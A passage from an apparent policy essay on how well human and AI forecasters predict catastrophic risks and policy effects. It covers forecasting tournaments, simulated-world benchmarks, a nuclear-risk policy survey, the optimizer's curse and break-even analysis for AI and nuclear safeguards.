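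Experts on AI safeguards could make the same mistake if developers publish their successes more readily than their failures. These experts also have no equivalent of the 126 trials to check their estimates against. The forecasters who predicted the results of the novice laboratory trial overestimated an effect too, although that trial tested access to AI rather than a safety measure.

AI models can also predict the results of some trials. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Human forecasters did no better. But correlation doesn't measure whether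 the predicted effects are the right size, since a forecaster who always predicted twice the true effect would have a correlation of 1.

All these trials measured how ordinary people respond to money, messages or reminders, mostly within minutes or weeks. People have little reason to evade something like a flu reminder, so a forecaster could be good at predicting these effects and still be unable to predict what a criminal group will do when an AI company blocks its requests.

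### Scoring answers to "what if" questions

Governments cannot run trials of most large decisions, or replay history to see what a different choice would have done. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the original superforecasting tournaments, still set up a programme called FOCUS to test counterfactual forecasts, which are claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The agency wanted analysts to learn better lessons from the past, and those lessons depend on such claims. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* says there had been little research on how accurate these claims are.

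The solution was to use worlds that researchers can run again. Its 2017 plan was to have forecasters read reports of *Civilization*, a strategy game, with computers playing every side. The method works like this:

1. The researchers run a game up to a certain turn and save it.
2. Forecasters read a report of the game and predict what would happen if one thing were different.
3. The researchers load the saved game, change that one thing, and let the game continue.
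4. They compare the predictions with the result.

Because the researchers make the change themselves, the comparison measures a causal effect.

According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the psychologists who had led the winning team in the earlier tournament, also entered a team in FOCUS. IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, and credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past. FOCUS demonstrated a way to score counterfactual forecasts, but IARPA's summary gives no accuracy scores and doesn't compare forecasting methods, so it is not evidence that people make such forecasts well.

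The Forecasting Research Institute has since revived the idea for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. In two pilot tests, they switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. In a placebo test, they gave one model a question that was worded like a conditional but involved no real change. The model's average error went from 0.169 to 0.165, so the wording alone had little effect on its accuracy.

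Ten people also tried the game, answering 24 questions about how many cities, how many technologies and how much money each civilisation would have. Their average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The group was far too small to show how well people can do, and Lee and colleagues treat it only as a check that people can take the test.

### The right direction and the wrong size

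A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* by Lee, Merrill and colleagues, followed in November 2026. In it, 24 AI models forecast events in three simulated worlds, and the researchers replayed each saved world 1,000 times. If a city flooded in 30 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability of a flood was 3%. This removes much of the luck from the scoring, because a forecast of 3% gets full marks whether or not the city floods in any one replay.

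In one test, models made a forecast about a Freeciv game, received a true fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact shifted the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

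In another test, closer to public policy, the models read about an epidemic in a simulated region of 5,000 people. They then predicted how many more people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. The vaccine cut the risk of infection at each exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. More capable models generally did better, and errors were larger for predictions further ahead.

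The score measures how well the models predicted infections under vaccination, which isn't quite the same as how well they predicted the vaccine's effect. In a hypothetical example, 2,400 people would be infected without the vaccine and 1,000 with it, and a model predicts 2,000 without it and 1,000 with it. The model gets a perfect score for its forecast under vaccination, but its forecasts imply that the vaccine prevents 1,000 infections when it really prevents 1,400.

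The simulated epidemic was also much easier to analyse than an AI policy. The report gave the models the disease's parameters, so they could have used the standard equations of epidemiology, but no such equations exist for the effect of a licensing law on bioterrorism. Lee and colleagues ran the epidemiological equations for the epidemics without a vaccine, and only 7 of the 24 models made more accurate forecasts than the equations did. The models would probably have done better with more reasoning, since the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose.

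### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Researchers have to wait years to check long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, noted that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on a few famous successes or failures, and that a proper experiment would take at least ten years.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores over all three periods, where lower is better.

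| Subject | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, mainly because they gave higher probabilities to the ones that did. Over 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both predicting no change and giving every country the average rate at which countries on the list went nuclear. That average is a tough standard because nobody could have known it in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and as forecasts reached further into the future, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast.

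The specialists' advantage is encouraging, since some sceptics think that forecasts 25 years ahead are worthless. But only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became nuclear powers, and the forecasters included just 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues checked how much the result depended on how history turned out, and found that the advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

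The researchers also chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. Borders and nuclear programmes change slowly, and experts already knew of several warning signs. AI changes much faster. The study tested only forecasts of what would happen, not estimates of what would have happened under a different policy.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. From June to October, participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, earning rewards for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups remained far apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

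By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
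| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though still badly. If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so they are far from independent and closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

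The forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups clearly beat well-educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

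The most important result for policy is that the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate short-term forecasters had also given the lowest estimates of existential risk, governments would have had some reason to believe those estimates.

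Short-term accuracy could still matter, because most of the 38 questions had little to do with extinction, and most participants had similar scores, which left little difference in skill to correlate with anything. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

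### Very small probabilities

People have trouble expressing small probabilities, whether or not they know the right answer. In the forecasts from 1988 and 1997, participants could choose only multiples of 10%, a scale that Tetlock and colleagues regret. The researchers told them to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and as a result 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who gave each of 21 countries a 4% chance of going nuclear would have expected about one of them to do so (0.84 on average), but would have had to answer zero for every country, which records a firm prediction that none would.

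People also misjudge how a small risk accumulates. A 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent. Someone who adds up the years will say 100%, and someone who assumes the risk is the same over any period may still say 1%. Experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate cumulative risk, so an expert's forecast for 2100 may be too low even if their forecast for next year is right.

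The form of a question can affect the answer more than what the respondent knows. After the persuasion tournament, researchers asked members of the American public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in odds, after seeing the odds of familiar rare events such as death by lightning, gave a median several orders of magnitude lower than people who answered with a percentage. Many people who write "1%" seem to mean only that something is unlikely. Experts have more practice with numbers, but a survey that offers only whole percentages could still push their answers up to 1% or down to zero.

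The simulated worlds test this more directly, at least for AI models. In Micropolis, a free version of the city-building game *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues selected 940 questions about disasters and other events whose true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. All 24 models' average forecasts were too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, though more capable models overestimated less.

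Part of this overestimation may come from how the researchers picked the questions. Suppose a written report fits two cities equally well, and a plane crash has a 1% chance in one and a 19% chance in the other. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who sees only the report should say 10% for both. Only the 1% city counts as a rare-event question, so on that question the forecast looks ten times too high. But question selection doesn't explain the results of all the models, since eight of the 24 did worse than a forecaster who used the average for the same question in other cities.

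The models made the opposite mistake about growth, underestimating how large numbers could become. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance that a number will stay below some level, it should exceed that level about a quarter of the time. In the longest Freeciv forecasts, this happened 56% of the time. When Lee and colleagues gave models historical data on measles in the United States, the number of cases 20 weeks later exceeded the models' 75% level 82% of the time. A model could therefore overestimate the chance that an outbreak starts and underestimate how large it becomes, and these errors may not cancel out.

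### What ten quiet years can show

Even a well-expressed small probability is hard to check. In the study of safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Suppose one expert treats 0.3% as a constant annual risk and another uses 1.5%. The first would see a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic and the second an 86% chance, so ten such years would do little to show which estimate was better.

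| What happens in ten years | If the annual risk is 0.3% | If the annual risk is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 97% | 86% |
| At least one catastrophe | 3% | 14% |

Both experts expected a decade without a catastrophe, which is only 1.13 times as likely if the risk is 3% as if it is 14% (0.97 / 0.86). A government that began by giving each expert a 50% chance of being right should, after such a decade, give the lower estimate a 53% chance. It would take about 190 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the lower estimate.

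A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as it is if the risk is 0.3%. It would take about 133 years without a catastrophe to offset that evidence. But one catastrophe would still not be conclusive, since it could also happen at the lower risk. The evidence would also come too late, because the forecasts were meant to help prevent the catastrophe.

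Testing a policy this way is even less practical. If a safeguard halves a 0.3% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from 97% to 98.5%.

Researchers can instead test forecasters on related events that happen more often. Abaluck suggests the release dates of AI models, their scores on new tests, and security incidents short of a disaster. These questions could expose someone who badly misunderstands AI, as the Mathematical Olympiad question did. They are less useful for judging whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the more accurate estimate of a risk. Lee and colleagues point out that forecasters who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on rare events.

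### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that, in preliminary rankings, 17 AI submissions placed above superforecasters on ForecastBench questions generated from data series such as share prices. AI has an advantage on these questions because it can look up a lot of data quickly. More surprisingly, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

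Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. An AI system might also do well by copying market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown.

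According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the 39 superforecasters had nine days, and from about halfway through they could see each other's forecasts and discuss every question. Good Judgment's objection that they worked "largely alone", although they usually do better in teams, is therefore a weaker one.

Metaculus gives its professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions at about the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. According to Metaculus, in spring 2026 the ten professionals had three days for each question and could talk to each other, while the AI systems had an hour and a half. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

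| Round | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to the right answer. Wilson reports that this gap had shrunk to about 0.3% by the summer of 2026, which is not a meaningful difference. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had always won "by a large margin" was already out of date. The best individual forecasters still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer round.

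*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first place and half of the top ten in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These contests test forecasts of what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares, but none tests forecasts of what a policy would do. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025, and Alexander reports that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they had not fully understood the idea of a conditional question. The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. They expected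 a new benchmark to give a better measure within a few months.

Several companies already sell AI-generated conditional forecasts. At least one also tries to isolate causal effects by having the AI consider many combinations of background events, which would take people far too long. Alexander knows of no study that shows how well this works. For now, the simulated vaccination campaign comes closest to testing forecasts of policy effects, and the closest real-world evidence is GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments.

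Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure Alexander lists is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A forecaster who expects slow progress may judge a safeguard against the wrong threat, for example by assuming that attackers in 2028 will have AI no better than today's.

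Abaluck would let regulators use AI forecasts to decide when to intervene, but only after the systems had been shown to perform well against human forecasters. Contests such as those run by Metaculus could show this for forecasts of what will happen if a company carries on as planned, but no contest yet shows it for forecasts of how much a particular regulation would help.

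## From estimates to a ranking of policies

To choose between policies, a government needs to know how well each would work, what it would cost, and how likely the necessary people are to adopt it. None of the AI panels estimated all of this, but a study of nuclear war came close. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked the same people about the level of the risk, the effects of six policies, the chance that governments would adopt them, and how much money would improve that chance.

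### The nuclear study

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran two surveys between March and August 2024. The first had 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, and all but three of them completed the second. Participants estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert's estimate was 5%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%.

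Everyone assessed these six policies:

- **Crisis network:** the leaders of all nuclear-armed states can talk to each other over a secure communications network.
- **Failsafe reviews:** each nuclear-armed state looks for ways it could launch a weapon by accident or mistake, and plans how to prevent them.
- **AI rules:** the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems, and keep high-risk models out of them.
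- **Test ban:** all nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty that bans nuclear tests.
- **Fissile material treaty:** the same five states, India and Pakistan agree to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons.
- **No sole authority:** the US president can no longer order a nuclear strike alone.

Participants also estimated the chance of adoption if a nonprofit received $500 million to campaign for the policy. The table shows the medians.

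| Policy | Experts: relative reduction | Experts: chance of adoption, without and with funding | Superforecasters: relative reduction | Superforecasters: chance of adoption, without and with funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 15% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15%, 30% | 10% | 7%, 10% |
| AI rules | 20% | 20%, 30% | 7% | 9%, 12% |
| Test ban | 10% | 6.5%, 10% | 5% | 5%, 7% |
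| No sole authority | 10% | 10%, 20% | 3% | 4%, 5% |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 5%, 6.5% | 3% | 5%, 9% |
| All six together | 50% | – | 42% | – |

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only a policy's causal effect. They gave the example of a new arms treaty between the United States and Russia, where participants should ignore what the treaty might reveal about relations between the two countries. It's unclear how well participants followed this instruction, but a concrete example probably helps more than the abstract instruction that failed in the experiments by Dafoe and colleagues.

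Experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies, although their estimates of the risk itself were not significantly different. They may have seen more treaties fail, as the nudge practitioners in the study by DellaVigna and Linos had seen more nudges fail, or they may have become too pessimistic about change. We can't tell which from the study, but 40% of its experts were under 35, so if the more experienced experts are right, the panel's medians are probably too optimistic about the policies.

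### Whether the six effects multiply

If the policies worked independently, the shares of the risk that they leave would multiply. For the experts, this gives

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.35

which is a reduction of 65%. The median expert expected only 50% from all six together, which suggests that the experts thought the policies would overlap. That is plausible, because a crisis network and failsafe reviews would both prevent some launches that begin with a false alarm.

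The superforecasters' figures show the opposite pattern. Their single-policy medians multiply to a reduction of 36%, but their median for the whole bundle was 42%. They may have thought that the policies would reinforce each other, or the gap could be an effect of using medians. For example, three forecasters might each think that a different one of three policies would halve the risk and that the other two would do nothing. The median effect of each policy would then be zero, even though all three forecasters expect the bundle to halve the risk.

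Medians can also make policies seem to overlap when nobody thinks they do. Each of the three forecasters might think that two of the policies would each halve the risk and the third would do nothing, but disagree about which policy is the useless one. The median reduction for each policy is then 50%. Without overlap, three such reductions would combine to 87.5%, but every forecaster expects 75% from the bundle. Only each participant's seven answers could show whether that participant expected the policies to overlap.

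The bundle is also a poor guide to what anyone could achieve. If governments decided on each policy independently, the experts' median estimates would imply a roughly one in 700,000 chance of all six being adopted. The real chance is higher, because states that agree on one treaty are more likely to agree on another, but Williams and colleagues still consider adoption of all six very unlikely.

### What $500 million might buy

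The crisis network shows how to combine the estimates. Multiply the risk by the relative reduction, and then by the increase in the chance of adoption that the money brings:

- Experts: 5% × 25% × 10 percentage points = 0.125 percentage points
- Superforecasters: 1% × 15% × 8 percentage points = 0.012 percentage points

If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, reducing its probability by 0.125 percentage points prevents 12,500 deaths on average, at a cost of $40,000 per death prevented. With the superforecasters' figures, the average is 1,200 deaths prevented, at about $417,000 each.

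Disagreement about the level of the risk accounts for more than half of this tenfold gap between the two groups. It contributes a factor of five, and half the gap on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of about three. The groups differ by a factor of 1.7 on how well the network would work, and by a factor of only 1.25 on how much the money would help.

Whether the gap matters depends on what else the funder could do with the money. A government willing to pay up to $5 million to prevent one death should fund the campaign whichever group is right. A donor who could buy mosquito nets instead should decline in both cases, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on nets could save a life. But a funder who could prevent deaths from AI-assisted epidemics for $100,000 each (an invented figure) would choose the nuclear campaign if the experts are right and the epidemic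 work if the superforecasters are.

### The limits of multiplying medians

The $40,000 figure looks more precise than it is. Multiplying the median risk by the median relative reduction gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points for the crisis network, but Williams and colleagues also published the median of the experts' individual absolute reductions, which is 0.85 points. They also calculated the factor by which each expert thought the money would raise the chance of adoption. The median factor was 1.4, which would raise the chance from 15% to 21%, not to the 25% in the table above.

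All of these are reasonable summaries of the same answers, but they give different results for the experts' two favourite policies:

| Calculation | Crisis network | Failsafe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk × median relative reduction × rise in median chance of adoption | 0.125 points | 0.150 points |
| Median absolute reduction × rise in median chance of adoption | 0.085 points | 0.075 points |
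| Median risk × median relative reduction × rise implied by median factor | 0.075 points | 0.075 points |
| Median absolute reduction × rise implied by median factor | 0.051 points | 0.038 points |

The reviews do better in the first comparison, equally well in the third and worse in the other two. The cost per death prevented by the crisis network ranges from $40,000 to about $98,000. Multiplying each expert's own estimates together and then averaging the results could give a much higher figure than any in the table, because a quarter of the experts put the risk at 18.5% or more.

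The timing also needs an adjustment. Participants estimated the network's effect assuming it would be running by January 2030, but they estimated the chance of adoption by a deadline three years later. A network that starts in 2033 has 12 years to prevent a catastrophe before 2045 instead of 15. If its benefits are spread evenly over those years, the experts' figure falls from 0.125 points to 0.1.

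Other omissions affect the result in both directions. The $500 million covers a campaign, but not the cost of building and running the network. The calculation also counts any catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and a large nuclear war could kill many times more. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness because unlikely but enormous wars probably account for much of a policy's benefit. The figures here illustrate the calculation and are not a reliable estimate of the cost of preventing a death.

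### The optimiser's curse

The study also covered 17 policies that concerned particular pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan. An agreement between the United States and China to notify each other of missile launches ranks first among all 23 policies by the second calculation in the table above. Its score is 0.45 points, more than five times that of the crisis network. Regular high-level talks between the two countries rank second, with 0.30 points.

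Only nine experts estimated the effect of either policy, compared with 98 for the crisis network. These nine had chosen to answer questions about China, and may have been unusually worried about nuclear war or unusually hopeful about diplomacy. Williams and colleagues advise caution in comparing policies across these small groups.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why the option with the highest estimated benefit usually turns out worse than estimated. Every estimate contains some error. Even if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the option ranked first is probably one whose benefit was overestimated.

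The table covers the case of three options, using figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The first two columns are in units of the errors' standard deviation.

| Gap between one option's true value and the next | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner really is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
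| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three AI policies would each reduce a risk by 20%, and a panel's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest of the three estimates will average 28.5%. This overestimate grows with the number of policies compared. With 30 equally good policies, it averages about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so the highest estimate would be about 40%.

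The policy with the highest estimated benefit may still be the right choice. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the problem is the inflated estimate of what the decision will achieve. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the policy with the highest one is still the best bet, so a government that has already decided to fund one of several policies can choose it. But a government deciding whether that policy is worth its cost should first lower the estimate.

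When some estimates are less certain than others, the curse can also lead to the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity projects. The 15 speculative projects were as good on average as the other 15, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually worse than the project with the highest estimate among the other 15.

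### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If nothing else is known, that can be the average of all the estimates. The corrected value is

average + w × (estimate − average)

where w = T² / (T² + E²). T is the standard deviation of the policies' true effects, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are small, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If they are large, w is close to 0 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the average.

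The experts' relative reductions for the six nuclear policies average 15.7%, with a variance of about 47. Nobody knows how large the errors are, so we assume a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a variance of 25. That leaves a variance of about 22 for real differences between the policies, so w is 22 / 47, or about 0.46.

| Policy | Experts' median | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 20% |
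| Failsafe reviews, AI rules | 20% | 18% |
| Test ban, no sole authority | 10% | 13% |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 13% |

The order stays the same because every estimate moves by the same proportion of its distance from the average. With the corrected 20%, the first calculation for the crisis network gives 0.1 points instead of 0.125, and the cost per death rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

The correction does change the order when panels differ in size. The median expert expected a 25% reduction from regular talks between the United States and China, the same as from the crisis network, but only about ten people answered the question about talks. If a panel a tenth of the size has errors about three times as large, E is about 15 and w falls to 0.09. The corrected estimate for the talks is then 16.5%, below the 20% for the crisis network.

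The weak point is the choice of T and E. Nobody sees the true effects, so the split between real differences and errors is partly a guess. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a wrong starting assumption leaves some bias in the corrected values. titotal adds that errors shared across the options weaken the curse, so a correction that treats errors as independent is too large.

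Moving estimates towards their average also doesn't correct an error the whole panel shares. If experts predict twice the true effect for every policy, as forecasters often do for nudges, both the average and the corrected values will be twice too high. To fix that, a researcher would need an outside record of how much similar policies achieved.

### Which errors change the ranking

An error in the estimated level of a risk that all the policies address does not change their ranking. An error in the estimated number of deaths does not change it either, as long as the policies prevent catastrophes of the same size.

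The answers support this. Participants also ranked the policies by how much they would like the $500 million to go to each campaign. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but both groups' average ranks put the six policies in the same order: the crisis network, failsafe reviews, AI rules, the test ban, the fissile material treaty, and an end to the president's sole authority.

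That order differs from the one we get by multiplying the experts' medians, which puts failsafe reviews first and ending sole authority fourth. Some of the difference may come from side effects, which the calculation leaves out. The median also doesn't show that 8% of experts thought ending sole authority would raise the risk, for example by making American threats less credible. The reviews would lose first place to the crisis network if the money raised their chance of adoption to 27% instead of 30%.

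A shared risk cancels out only if the policies address the same parts of it. Some participants thought failsafe reviews would do little because they mainly prevent accidents, which these participants considered a small part of the danger. AI-assisted epidemics present a similar problem. Suppose model safeguards stop 60% of the attacks that use AI, while DNA screening stops 40% of all attacks. (These numbers are invented.)

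| Share of the risk from attacks that use AI | Reduction from model safeguards | Reduction from DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |

A panel that overestimates how many attackers would use AI could therefore rank the two measures wrongly, even if it is right about how well each one works and about the total risk.

A funder who ranks measures against different risks, such as AI misuse, nuclear war and natural pandemics, will tend to favour measures against the risk that experts have overestimated most. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal tries to measure this effect by simulating 100 threats to humanity. In the simulation, estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction, and the threat that looks most dangerous is overestimated by a median factor of 60,000.

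That number depends heavily on an assumption about which threats exist. In the simulation, nine out of ten threats have a true probability below one in a million, and only one in 100,000 has a probability of 1% or more, so an estimate of 1% is almost certainly a mistake. A commenter in *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* objects that the simulation rules out serious threats from the start and leaves no room for learning from evidence. The objection is fair, because people who worry about AI don't think of it as a random draw from a list of mostly harmless threats. titotal also calls the result highly uncertain. The simulation is still a useful warning about comparing a well-studied risk with one for which estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

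A ranking of single policies can also mislead a government that adopts two, because their effects may overlap. In another invented example, policy A removes 25% of a risk, B removes 20% and C removes 10%. B mostly prevents the same false alarms as A, so once A is in force, B removes only another 5% of the original risk. C addresses a separate danger and removes another 7.5%. A government that can afford two policies should therefore adopt A and C, even though B alone removes more risk than C alone.

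Williams and colleagues asked about each policy alone and about all six together, so their results don't show which policies overlap. Six policies make only 15 pairs, so a researcher could ask about every pair, perhaps by giving each expert a few.

### Break-even analysis

A government can often do without a precise estimate by using break-even analysis, which calculates how large a policy's effect would have to be to justify its cost. Experts then only have to judge whether the real effect is larger or smaller than that.

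The smallest reduction in probability that justifies a policy is

cost / (deaths in a catastrophe × value of preventing one death)

If each death is valued at $5 million and a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the $500 million nuclear campaign is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Given the superforecasters' estimates of the risk and of how much the money would help adoption, the campaign meets that threshold if the crisis network reduces the risk by at least 1.25%. Three quarters of the superforecasters expected a reduction of 5% or more, so the campaign would be worth its cost even if the network were much less effective than the median superforecaster thinks.

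For the donor who can save a life for $5,000, the campaign would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point to be as good as the alternative, which is impossible on either group's figures. Even if the network removed the entire risk, the campaign would lower the probability by only 0.5 points on the experts' estimates, because the money raises the chance of adoption by ten percentage points. The donor could still prefer the campaign if a typical catastrophe would kill far more than 10 million people. If the campaign lowers the probability by 0.125 points, as the experts estimate, the catastrophe would have to kill about 80 million.

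The same method works for an AI policy. Suppose a law on DNA screening costs $100 million a year, and an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. At $5 million per death, preventing one epidemic is worth $500 billion, so the law has to lower the annual risk by 0.02 percentage points. The relative reduction this requires depends on the risk without the law:

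| Annual risk without the law | Relative reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 1.25% | 1.6% |
| 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.05% | 40% |
| 0.005% | Impossible, even if the law removes the whole risk |

If the risk is 0.3% or more, screening would justify its cost whether it removed 20% of the risk or 60%, so the government doesn't need to know which. But a quarter of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.005% or less, and at that level no screening law could justify this cost by preventing such epidemics. Asking more about how well screening works would not settle that disagreement, so the researcher should ask the experts about the level of risk instead.

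A policy can be worth adopting even if most experts think it will fall short of the break-even point, because its average effect may still exceed that point. Suppose the risk is 0.3%, and a government sees a 70% chance that attackers will get around a law and it will achieve nothing, and a 30% chance that it will halve the risk. The law will probably fail, but its average reduction is 15%, more than twice the 6.7% needed to break even.

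## Whether such numbers should guide AI governance

Break-even analysis lets a government act on rough estimates, but some critics think estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too poor even for that. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object only to governments relying on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, researchers may study that probability and companies may act on it, but a government that limits people's freedom must give them a reason they could be expected to accept. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would deprive many people of something they value, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's guess justifies that.

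### Past cases, theory and track records

Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for instance, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

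A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

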